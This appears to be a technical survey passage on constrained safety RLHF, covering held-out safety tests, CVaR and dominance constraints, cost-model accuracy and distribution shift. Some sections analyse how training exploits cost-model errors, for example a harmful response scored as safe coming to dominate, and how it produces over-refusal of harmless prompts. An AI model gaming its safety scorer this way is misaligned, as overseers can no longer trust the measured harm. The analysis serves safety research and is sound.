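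A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples, with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed the last two, while HC-RLHF met all five. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a single run per limit can't establish a failure rate. A developer could also have lowered Safe RLHF's target to allow for its error, or added the same held-out test. Adding the test would have given Safe RLHF the same guarantee, since the guarantee comes from the test and not from the training objective.

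The stricter constraint did not make the models less helpful in these experiments. When GPT-4o-mini judged responses to 100 unseen prompts, the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B beat the Safe RLHF version by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and by 46% to 29% on harmlessness, and the rest were ties.

### Testing more than one model

A developer whose model fails the test may adjust the training and try again. Each unsafe model has up to a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, so over ten attempts the chance that at least one unsafe model passes can be as high as 50%. Using fresh prompts for every attempt makes the tests independent, but this only lowers the limit to about 40%.

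A developer who plans for ten attempts can divide δ by ten and run each test at 99.5% confidence. For 1,000 prompts and a range of 60 points, this raises Hoeffding's margin only from 2.3 to 3.1 points. The correction remains valid on a single test set if the developer learns only that the previous model failed and stops at the first pass, because the sequence of models to try is then fixed before anyone sees the results.

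The test stops being valid once the developer reads the failed responses and trains against them. The next model then depends on the test prompts, so its costs on them may be lower than on new prompts. A valid retest needs fresh prompts and a smaller δ for each attempt. HC-RLHF avoids this problem by testing one candidate and returning no model if it fails.

Several thresholds can raise the same problem as several models. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets score thresholds from calibration data to keep several risks within their budgets at once. In a language-model task with two safety risks and one uncertainty risk, it lost less helpfulness than the earlier method Learn then Test.

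### Assumptions behind a passed test

The certificate concerns the cost assigned by the cost model, so testing on fresh prompts doesn't reveal harm that the model misses. It also assumes that the provider keeps the sampling settings used in the test and that users send prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that rare harmful prompts may become common, or that users may rephrase their requests to evade detection.

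HC-RLHF's limit is also hard to interpret, because its cost model learns from comparisons alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. The test can confirm that the average cost is below zero, but nothing in the cost model's training makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Limits on a quantile or on the worst responses

The constraint itself can also limit more than the average. Two common choices are:

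- **Quantile, or value at risk (VaR).** The 90% quantile is the lowest value that at least 90% of costs do not exceed. Keeping it at or below 0 means that at most 10% of responses have a positive cost.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** At the 90% level, this is the average cost of the worst 10% of responses.

A CVaR limit is stricter than a quantile limit at the same level, because it also depends on how bad the worst responses are. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that uses CVaR in the RLHF objective, so that training maximizes the average reward of the worst responses. This improves those responses but doesn't limit how bad they can be.

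Strong duality still holds under a quantile limit when every policy is allowed. Such a limit caps the share of responses above a threshold. That share is the expected value of a yes-or-no score, so the limit is an ordinary expectation constraint and Slater's condition again gives a zero duality gap.

CVaR behaves differently. It satisfies

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(c(x, y) − t, 0)] / 0.1

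at the 90% level. For a fixed t, the expression is linear in the policy, but a minimum of linear functions is concave, and an upper limit on a concave function can give a non-convex set of policies. The two-answer example without a KL penalty shows the consequence. Here p is again the probability of the harmful answer A, and the limit is 0.

| Limited quantity | Allowed values of p | Best constrained value P | Dual value D |
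|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% quantile | Up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 90% | Up to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| CVaR formula with t fixed at −1 | Up to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For any multiplier on CVaR, at least one optimal policy always gives A or always gives B. All of that policy's responses have the same cost, so its CVaR equals its average cost. The dual function is therefore the same as for a limit on average cost, and the search for a multiplier uses no information about the tail. Adding a KL penalty doesn't fix this. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B with equal probability, P is −0.44 and D is −0.04.

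As a possible remedy, based on the last row of the table, a developer can fix t, solve an ordinary constrained problem, and repeat this for other values of t. Each of these problems has zero duality gap under Slater's condition. The bounds for neural networks also apply, but dividing by 0.1 loosens them because it can make the constrained quantity ten times as large.

In other fields, a CVaR limit is usually easier to handle than a quantile limit. *A Stochastic Primal-Dual Method for Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk Constraints* (2019) recommends CVaR as a convex substitute for quantile limits, which are typically non-convex. That comparison applies when the decision is something like a vector of quantities and the cost is convex in it. For a language model, the decision is a probability distribution, and the quantile limit is the easier one.

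Another way to keep duality is to average before measuring risk. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2022) proves strong duality for CVaR and other convex risk measures applied to a conditional average, and gives counterexamples for some simpler formulations. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2023) extends the result to learning problems such as classification and regression.

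For a language model, the corresponding constraint averages the cost over the responses to each prompt and then limits the mean of these averages over the worst 10% of prompts. The per-prompt averages are linear in the policy and CVaR is a convex function of them, so the problem with a KL penalty is convex and has no duality gap under Slater's condition. At the same threshold, this constraint is stricter than one on the expected cost and looser than one on every prompt. It prevents a model from concentrating its harm on a few prompts, but low-cost responses can still offset high-cost responses to the same prompt.

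Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a quantile limit to supervised fine-tuning. They start from a dataset of prompts with safe answers and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each answer. At most 5% of the answers may lose more than 0.1, a fall of about 10% in probability. Since a count has no useful gradient, they replace it with the ramp

max(1 + 10 · (loss of log-probability − 0.1), 0),

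which is never smaller than the count's score of 0 or 1. This simplifies to ten times the rectified loss, so with these settings the method limits the average rectified loss to 0.005. It is also the CVaR formula at the 95% level with t fixed at 0. The substitute is cautious: a uniform loss of 0.01 would break it, even though no answer comes near the 0.1 threshold.

Entesari and Fazlyab's algorithm follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient unless that would bring the model too close to the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction that avoids this. It carries no multiplier from step to step. They tested it on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data, and report that it consistently outperformed existing defenses. The guarantee of staying within the limit requires exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches.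 The guarantee also applies to recorded answers, not to the responses the model generates.

### Dominance constraints in RAD

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to control the whole cost distribution with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It builds on first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained model's cost exceeds any given threshold no more often than the reference model's cost does. Equivalently, every quantile of the trained model's cost is at or below the same quantile of the reference model's cost.

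A true dominance constraint would preserve strong duality. With finitely many possible responses, it is equivalent to finitely many linear constraints, one per threshold, each with its own multiplier. The reference model satisfies all of them, which is enough for strong duality when the constraints are linear.

RAD uses a simpler constraint with a single multiplier. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) be the cost quantiles of the reference and trained models at level q. The constraint is

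the average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) ≥ κ.

This measure adds up the improvements and ignores any quantiles that get worse. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the trained model has a cost of −20 half the time and 20 the other half. The average improvement is 10, which satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. Yet half the responses have become much more harmful, and the average cost hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues state that the measure does not by itself certify dominance, and that their bounds on risk hold in full only if the deteriorations vanish. They say this typically happens near convergence.

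Strong duality also fails under the simpler constraint. In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, with an even reference model and κ = 0.5, the model may give A at most 25% of the time. P is therefore 0.25, while D is 0.5.

To train with this constraint, RAD treats it as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving probability from a cost u of the trained model to a cost v of the reference model is max(v − u, 0). The algorithm estimates both distributions from sampled responses and adds a small entropy term so that the solution changes smoothly with the costs. It then finds the transport plan by Sinkhorn iterations, which alternately rescale the rows and columns of a matrix until both have the required totals. The resulting gradient gives each response a bonus for every quantile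 that its cost does not exceed.

A weighting function can give some quantiles of the cost distribution more weight than others. Equal weights target the average cost, and putting all the weight on the top 10% targets CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. The cost model scored the responses, and the ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

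| Training | Share of safe responses |
|---|---|
| Example answers only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 |
| RAD, weight near the 90% quantile | 88% ± 10 |
| RAD, weight rising linearly | 94% ± 3 |
| RAD, top 10% only (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, three other weightings that favor high costs | 96% |

Two of the seven RAD variants had a lower safe share than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer than the baselines. RAD also uses a different policy-gradient method, which could affect the comparison. The variant with equal weights helps control for this because it uses RAD's optimizer but targets the average cost. Its result is close to Safe RLHF's, which suggests that the other variants' gains come from their emphasis on high costs.

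With that emphasis, the CVaR variant had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and it won fewer comparisons on the reward model's score. The three weightings in the last row did about as well as Safe RLHF on reward.

RAD includes no held-out test, but a developer could add one. For a single model, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the share of responses above every cost threshold at once, with a margin of 3.9 percentage points at each for 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to confirm dominance at the thresholds that matter most, which the reference model exceeds only 1% of the time. Testing a single high quantile is easier. With 299 independent prompts, the highest observed cost is an upper bound on the 99% quantile at 95% confidence. A test of CVaR at that level also needs a known maximum cost, because CVaR depends on how high the unseen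 costs can go.

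## Measurements of how well the learned cost tracks harm

The theorems and the held-out tests take the learned cost c(x, y) as given, so a model can satisfy E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ and still do more harm than the limit is meant to allow. How much more depends on where the cost model sets its zero point and how large its errors are on the trained model's responses.

### What fixes the zero point

Dai and colleagues train the cost model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let y₁ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and y₂ the other one. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 if annotators labeled that response harmful and −1 if they labeled it harmless. The loss for the pair is

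−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂)).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. The label terms have the same form if we treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0 and is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The predicted chance that annotators would label a response with cost c unsafe is then σ(c).

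As with rewards, adding a number h(x) to the cost of every response to the prompt x leaves the comparison term unchanged. Only the label terms of the loss depend on this shift. If the shift is the same for all prompts, the loss is lowest when the average of σ(c) over the labeled responses equals the share that annotators labeled unsafe.

The shift doesn't change the best policy for a fixed multiplier either. In the Gibbs formula, it multiplies all of a prompt's weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But it raises the measured cost by the average of h(x), which has the same effect as lowering the limit by that amount, so the multiplier that meets the limit changes.

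In the two-answer example with β = 1, the correct multiplier is 0.5 and the model gives the harmful answer A half the time. If the cost model scores everything 0.245 too low, the best multiplier falls to 0.25, the model gives A 62% of the time, and its true expected cost is 0.245 over the limit. If every score is 0.245 too high, the multiplier rises to 0.75 and the model refuses more than it needs to. An error of +1 breaks Slater's condition, because even constant refusal then has a measured cost of 0.

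Comparisons alone can therefore show which responses are safer, but not whether a model meets its limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduced SACPO, one of the methods in the RePO comparison. Like PD-DPO, SACPO trains directly on comparisons, without a cost model. But the developer can't find the right λ from the comparisons, and Wachi and colleagues tried a wide range of values. In a variant that needs less computation, they trained one model with a deliberately large λ and averaged its weights with those of the model trained only for helpfulness. Choosing among the mixtures still requires an outside measure of safety.

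### The 2023 accuracy figures

Dai and colleagues tested the cost model from each round on held-out pairs. They also trained a combined model on data from all three rounds and used it only for evaluation.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Combined | 70.44% | 85.83% |

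Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately a model can predict their rankings. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. If a share p of annotators would choose the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 66.53% corresponds to a p of about 0.79. If the safety figure refers to rankings, as the comparison with a single preference suggests, no model could correctly predict one annotator's choice more than about 79% of the time. The measured ranking accuracy of 70 to 76% is not far from that limit.

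Classification accuracy fell by 11 points in the second round, when the researchers added red-team prompts. The new prompts may have been harder to judge, although other parts of the data changed too. Peng and colleagues got little improvement from a newer base model, Llama3.2-3B. Their cost model, trained on the same project's data, had an accuracy of 66.57% for ranking and 85.99% for classification.

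When harm is rare, a developer could hardly use a cost model with a 14% error rate to tell a perfectly safe model from one that is occasionally harmful. If the cost model were wrong equally often on safe and unsafe responses, it would give a positive cost to 14.1% of the perfectly safe model's responses. The figure would be 15.9% for a model that is harmful 2.45% of the time, the rate crowdworkers found for Beaver-v3.

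Classification accuracy also ignores the size of an error. Harmful responses with costs of −0.1 and −20 each count as one mistake, but when costs are averaged, the second can offset far more harm in other responses.

### A critical audit

Pandit and colleagues, who replaced the Safe RLHF cost model with a classifier, report much worse results for the original model. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, it gave a positive cost to all 534 unsafe responses but also to 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%. Their classifier, trained on Safe RLHF training data, was right 97.0% of the time.

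They attribute the false alarms to keywords. In one example, a response refuses to help obtain government secrets and warns that social engineering is dangerous and unethical. The old cost model scored this response 0.70, which counts as unsafe. They also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human evaluators accepted 221 of the Safe RLHF model's responses to the harmless prompts and 179 of its responses to the harmful ones. The new classifier accepted 225 and 187, while the old cost model accepted 18 and 14, or about 7% of each group.

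The selected examples fit the keyword explanation, but these totals show only that the old cost model gave almost every response a positive score. A misplaced zero point would have the same effect, and a developer could correct it by subtracting a constant. Checking whether another threshold separates safe responses from unsafe ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a further experiment on 1,000 prompts from the new test set, the old cost model accepted only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's responses, and human experts judged 8 of them (8.5%) unsafe. The new classifier accepted 786, of which the experts judged 72 (9.2%) unsafe. If the old scores were merely too high, the 94 responses with the lowest costs should have been the safest, but they were unsafe nearly as often as the 786. So besides its misplaced zero point, the old cost model probably ranks responses badly on these prompts.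 Showing that keywords are the reason would require responses that differ in wording but not in meaning.

The audit also probably doesn't reflect how the cost model normally behaves. When Peng and colleagues applied the first-round cost model to Alpaca-7B's responses, it rated 44% of them safe. GPT-4o rated 48% safe on a sample of the same prompts. A cost model that rates nearly everything unsafe would not come this close to GPT-4o's figure. A different version of the cost model or different text formatting could explain the conflict with the audit.

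Pandit and colleagues also argue that the loss is flawed. They reason that comparisons should outweigh labels as the number of responses to a prompt grows, because K responses have K labels but form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and a slightly less safe one gets a cost above zero once there are about five responses. But the loss that Dai and colleagues print counts both labels again in every pair, so it has two label terms for each comparison term. With that weighting, the best cost for the second response is −0.45, which is still safe. If the first response's cost can also change, both costs can fall far below zero while staying well apart.

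Nor can comparisons push all the scores up together, since the best overall shift depends only on the labels.

A milder version of the objection holds, because comparisons and labels share one scale that human judgments may not fit. Suppose annotators call one response unsafe 20% of the time and another 45% of the time, but rank the second as more harmful in 95% of comparisons. The best fit to this pair predicts unsafe rates of 13% and 52%, so the second response gets a positive cost even though most annotators would call it safe.

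The evidence on dropping comparisons altogether is mixed. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less in GPT-4's evaluation than with their own cost model. The classifier in Certifiable Safe RLHF did better than that cost model under the same Lagrangian objective. The two classifiers differ in their training data and output scale, so the results don't show whether labels alone are enough.

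### How training finds the errors

Testing the cost model on held-out pairs measures its accuracy on responses from the model that produced the data. Constrained training then changes that model using the cost model's scores, including the wrong ones.

The two-answer example can be extended with a third response, C. It is as helpful and as harmful as A (reward 1, true cost 1), but the cost model scores it at −1. The reference model gives C 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and the refusal B, so the cost model scores 99% of the reference model's responses correctly. The table shows the exact solution of the constrained problem with a cost limit of 0.

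| β | Best λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 50% | 47.4% | 2.6% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0 | 1.00 |

With the weaker KL penalty, nearly every response is harmful, even though strong duality still holds, the policy is optimal, and the measured cost is exactly at the limit. A held-out test with the same cost model would not detect this harm.

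The same selection happens when errors are small and spread over many responses. Suppose the errors in the cost follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s among the reference model's responses to a prompt, and are unrelated to the reward and the true cost. Reweighting by exp(−λc / β) then favors the responses that look safer than they are, and the true average cost exceeds the measured one by

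λ · s² / β.

With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the difference is 2.5 points. Real errors are bounded, and a short training run doesn't reach the Gibbs policy, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

Peng and colleagues scale the reward and cost terms because a model that overfits to the two scoring networks can start to write meaningless text that scores well.

One remedy is to label the trained model's responses and retrain the cost model on them, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. The cost model is not retrained on responses from the model produced in the last round.

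Constraints can also limit overoptimization. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Once a reward model's score passes a certain point, further increases go with worse evaluations. The method uses constraints to keep each score within the range where it is still a useful guide, and Lagrange multipliers set the weight of each reward model. The useful range for one reward model depends on how strongly it correlates with the others, so a developer can't determine each range separately. A second version of the method searches for the point where each score stops being useful during a single training run.

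The equivalent for a cost model would be a floor below which training stops lowering the average cost. Safe RLHF already has something similar, because its multiplier falls once the average is under the limit. Neither mechanism helps in the example with C, where the average never goes below the limit and the error is in which responses produce that average.

Choosing among candidates at inference time has the same weakness. Suppose a system in the example draws candidates from the reference model and applies a penalty large enough to rule out A. It then returns C whenever C is among the candidates, which happens 10% of the time with ten candidates and 63% with a hundred. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that drawing more candidates can hurt when the scores are imperfect. They propose picking a candidate at random, with better-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the best-scoring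 one.

### Bounds on the true violation

Let e(x, y) be the true cost minus the learned cost. The true expected cost of the trained policy is its measured cost plus the average of e over its own responses. If a developer knows only the average squared error on the reference model's responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|average of e under π| ≤ √(average of e² under π_ref) · √C,

where C, the coverage coefficient, is the average of (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))² under π_ref. It is 1 if the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy moves to responses that the reference model rarely gives.

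In the three-answer example, the root-mean-square error is 0.2. With β = 1, C is 1.03, so the bound is 0.20, while the actual difference is 0.05. With β = 0.1, C is 25.4 and the bound is 1.01, while the actual difference is 1.00, so the inequality is nearly tight in the worst case.

The bound is nevertheless of little use for a real language model, because C is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. A divergence of 20 over a long response makes √C at least 22,000. Even a root-mean-square error of 0.001 points would then allow a true violation of 22 points. Pandit and colleagues' analysis of inference-time selection has the same kind of coverage term in a bound on the penalized objective.

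Wachi and colleagues prove a bound for SACPO that starts from errors on individual responses. Let u_r and u_g be upper bounds on the errors in the estimated reward and safety scores of a response, let λ̂ be the multiplier in use, and let B limit the size of the scores. If the trained policy meets the safety requirement according to the estimated scores, its true shortfall is at most the average, over the responses of the truly optimal policy, of

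u_g · exp((2/β) · (u_r + λ* · u_g + |λ* − λ̂| · B)).

The exponential comes from the Gibbs formula. An error of Γ in the net score can change a response's weight by a factor of exp(Γ/β), and errors in the other responses' scores can change the normalizing constant by the same factor, for a total of exp(2Γ/β). With β = 0.1, this multiplies the bound by 7.4 when Γ = 0.1 and by 22,000 when Γ = 0.5. The theorem is informative only if the scores are accurate to within roughly β.

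The proof assumes that the true reward and safety scores are linear in known features of the prompt and response, which makes u_g small for responses whose features the data cover well. Each comparison covers only the difference in features between two responses to the same prompt, so a feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. Collecting more comparisons never shrinks that feature's contribution to u_g, so the missing zero point leaves a permanent gap in coverage.

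A developer can avoid coverage terms by having people label the final model's responses and applying a held-out test to those labels. The resulting bound covers only harm that the annotators recognize, but training could not have exploited the sample.

### Disagreement between judges

RePO's evaluation of Safe RLHF shows how much a safety rate can depend on the judge and the prompts. For Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF, the cost model used in training rated 90.58% of responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 51.16% safe. Most of the 39-point gap comes from the prompts. The cost model scored responses to the Safe RLHF project's test prompts, whereas GPT-4o's figure covers responses to 100 of those prompts and about 400 from four other sets.

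In Peng and colleagues' results broken down by prompt set, GPT-4o rated 81% of the Safe RLHF responses safe on the 100 prompts from the project's own test set. The choice of prompts thus accounts for about 30 points of the 39-point difference. The remaining 10 or so are probably a real difference, but it could be small, because the sampling error with 100 prompts is around 8 points either way.

For every model in the study, the table compares the cost model's scores on the whole test set with GPT-4o's scores on the sample of 100.

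| Starting model | Training | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 48.0% | −4.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 81.0% | +9.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 69.0% | +11.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 94.0% | +2.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Example answers only | 41.6% | 37.0% | +4.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 73.0% | +3.7 |
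| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 35.0% | +18.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 86.0% | +5.5 |

The cost model was more lenient than GPT-4o toward all six models with safety training, by about 9 points on average. For the two models without it, the differences nearly cancel. We would expect this pattern if training selects for the cost model's errors, but the sizes of the differences don't fit that explanation well. SACPO never uses the cost model in training, yet it shows the largest differences, while RePO, which trains against the cost model directly, shows small ones. SACPO learns from human judgments from the same project as the cost model, so it may pick up some of the same errors. GPT-4o's standards could also explain part of the differences, since it was instructed to give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions.

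The audit by Pandit and colleagues found the opposite error, with the cost model far stricter than people. If both sets of results are right, the direction of the error depends on the prompts and responses, so no single correction to the zero point would fix it.

GPT-4's helpfulness ratings can also be skewed by safety. In early experiments, Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness and safety on the same red-team prompts and found that GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers did. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts. The original Safe RLHF evaluation used the same prompts for both, so GPT-4 may have counted some of the Safe RLHF models' harmlessness as helpfulness.

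## Evidence on prompts unlike those in training

A model that meets its cost limit on the training prompts can exceed it in use because those prompts are an unrepresentative sample of what users send, or because users start sending different kinds of prompts. More data of the same kind reduces the sampling error but doesn't help if the kinds of prompts change.

### New prompts from the same distribution

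Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend a standard framework of learning theory to problems with constraints. Under their definition, a learning rule succeeds if, given enough samples, it returns a model that meets three conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Its average loss is at most ε above the best value possible under the constraints.
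- It exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε.
- It meets each limit on individual data points, except on a set of points with total probability at most ε.

Chamon and Ribeiro prove that constraints don't make learning harder in this sense. If the losses are bounded and a class of models can learn without constraints, it can also learn with them, by minimizing the training loss subject to the constraints on the training sample. The number of samples it needs is

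N ≥ constant × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way.

We can roughly estimate this number for a large network by counting weight settings instead of computing d. If costs span 60 points, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 140 trillion prompts to guarantee that, for every possible setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights, the average cost on the sample is within 1 point of the true average. If training adjusts only 4 million weights, it still requires about 80 billion. Safe RLHF datasets contain tens of thousands of prompts or comparisons, which is far too few for this guarantee. A held-out test needs far fewer prompts because it evaluates a single model, chosen before anyone sees the results.

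Networks often generalize much better than such bounds suggest. In one of Chamon and Ribeiro's experiments, a small network predicted people's incomes. Reversing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the test set. After the network was trained with a constraint on every individual, the same reversal changed the prediction for less than 1%.

Chamon and Ribeiro also prove a bound for training with multipliers, but it requires convex losses with bounded slope. The expected cost meets this requirement because it is linear in the response probabilities, but the KL penalty doesn't, because its slope grows without bound as a probability approaches zero. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the model is trained almost to completion for each value of the multipliers. They acknowledge that the theorem no longer holds when training alternates between updating the model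 and the multipliers, though they got good results by updating the multipliers once per epoch.

A developer who freezes the model and calibrates only the multiplier has a single number to learn, so the error bound does not depend on the size of the network. Chittepu and colleagues derive such a bound for N calibration prompts with K responses each. The part that depends on N is modest, but the part that depends on K grows exponentially as β shrinks. Even if the largest multiplier considered, the bounds on reward and cost, and β are all 1, that part is about 1,500/√K, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. Nevertheless, the calibrated multiplier brought the average cost to the limit on held-out prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the training data for the reward and cost models.

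### Rare prompts and strict constraints

A constraint on every prompt is harder to learn from samples than a constraint on an average. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, study constraints that must hold with probability one, using a separate multiplier for each data point. Their bound on the error in the dual value is

2 × (sampling error of the objective) + γ × (sampling error of the constraint),

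where γ is the largest multiplier. A multiplier is large at a point that strongly affects the best solution but rarely appears in the data.

Their example has a single number θ to choose. It should be as close as possible to 1, but must not exceed any value x that a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 can produce. The solution is θ = 0. A learner who sees only N samples sets θ to the smallest of them. If all values are equally likely, the error is around 1/N. But suppose that small values are very rare, with

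P(a sample is at most x) = exp(1 − 1/x).

The smallest of 1,000 samples is then typically about 0.13, and the smallest of a million is about 0.07, so a thousand times as much data only roughly halves the error.

On new draws from the same distribution, the learner with 1,000 samples breaks the constraint about 0.1% of the time. If the distribution changes so that all values are equally likely, the same θ breaks it 13% of the time. Similarly, a language model can fail on rare prompts, and those failures barely affect test results until the prompts become common.

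Boero and colleagues propose capping the multipliers at γ, which is equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of γ per unit. The cap makes the problem learnable from samples by relaxing the constraint where it is hardest to satisfy relative to how often the data cover those cases. In safety training, those cases could be the rare prompts that matter most.

### The mix of prompts

An expected constraint depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −12 on ordinary prompts and 8 on risky ones. If 30% of prompts are risky, the overall average is

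0.7 × (−12) + 0.3 × 8 = −6.

If 70% of the prompts are risky, the average is 2, which breaks the limit of 0. The same model satisfies that limit when the risky share is below 60%.

If the constraint affects the solution, its multiplier is positive, and perfect training would make the average cost on the training mix exactly equal to the limit. That would leave no margin, so if risky prompts have a higher average cost than ordinary ones, even a small increase in their share would break the constraint.

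The training mix also affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. Suppose the mix combines the risky prompts from the two-answer example with harmless prompts, β = 1, and the reference model answers or refuses each prompt with equal probability. For a harmless prompt, the answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −2. Both responses are safe, but the refusal has the lower cost. The table shows the best policies for an average cost limit of −1.

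| Risky share in training | Multiplier | Harmless prompts refused | Risky prompts answered | Average cost at 30% risky | Average cost at 70% risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.58 | 40% | 46% | −1.00 | −0.47 |
| 70% | 1.45 | 61% | 13% | −1.35 | −1.00 |

The model trained on mostly harmless prompts exceeds the limit when risky prompts become common. The model trained on mostly risky prompts stays within the limit on both mixes, but it refuses most harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues describe the same pattern, warning that safety compensation can make some responses overly restrictive while others remain unsafe. With their rectified cost, both responses to a harmless prompt would score 0, so the model would refuse 27% of these prompts whatever the penalty weight, the same share as without the constraint.

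Chittepu and colleagues warn that their calibrated multiplier may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and the prompts in use. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times, computing a multiplier for each resample, and using a high quantile of those multipliers. They don't analyze this method. It accounts for sampling noise but not for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set, since every resample lacks them too. With a large calibration set, the multipliers are also nearly equal, so using a high quantile adds little margin.

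### Bounds on the effect of a shift

Let m(x) be the average cost of the model's responses to the prompt x. If the distribution of prompts changes from P to Q and the model stays the same, then

|average of m under Q − average of m under P| ≤ (highest m − lowest m) × TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of prompts. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no prompts in common.

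In the example with costs of −12 and 8, raising the risky share from 30% to 70% gives a distance of 0.4 if the prompts within each group stay the same. If m is −12 for every ordinary prompt and 8 for every risky one, the bound is 20 × 0.4 = 8 points, which equals the change from −6 to 2. A developer who knows only that costs span 60 points gets a bound of 60 × 0.4 = 24 points. With that 60-point range, a model 6 points below its limit is certain to stay within it only if the distance is at most 0.1.

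At a distance of 1, the bound allows any change within the range of costs, so it is uninformative. This happens easily with text. If users begin every prompt with a greeting that never appears in the training data, the distance is 1, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. Translating every prompt into another language also gives a distance of 1, and this could change the model's behavior a great deal. The bound is the same in both cases because the distance doesn't account for similarity between prompts that aren't identical.

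Limiting the average cost over the worst prompts gives more useful protection. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in training, the new average cost can't exceed the training average of m over the worst 10% of prompts (the CVaR over prompts). Keeping this CVaR below the limit therefore protects against all such shifts. The model in the example fails this stricter requirement because its worst 10% of prompts are all risky and have an average cost of 8.

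A developer can instead sort prompts into categories and set a separate limit for each, with one multiplier per category. A model that meets every limit will still meet them all if the mix of categories changes, but not necessarily if the prompts within a category change.

### Robust constrained reinforcement learning

In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the developer specifies a set of environments the policy might face. The goal is to maximize worst-case reward while satisfying the constraint in every one of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample showing that strong duality can fail in this setting.

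An agent starts in state s₀, where it receives a reward of 1 per step and can either stay or try to move to state s₁. Each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. The agent receives no reward in s₁ and always returns from it to s₀. The constraint requires the agent's discounted time in s₁ to be at least ρ in the worst case, with a discount factor of 0.5.

The worst case for the reward is that attempts succeed 75% of the time, since success takes the agent away from s₀. The worst case for the constraint is that they succeed only 25% of the time. If u is the worst-case time in s₁, the worst-case reward works out to

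3 / (1 + u) − 1, for u between 0 and 2/9.

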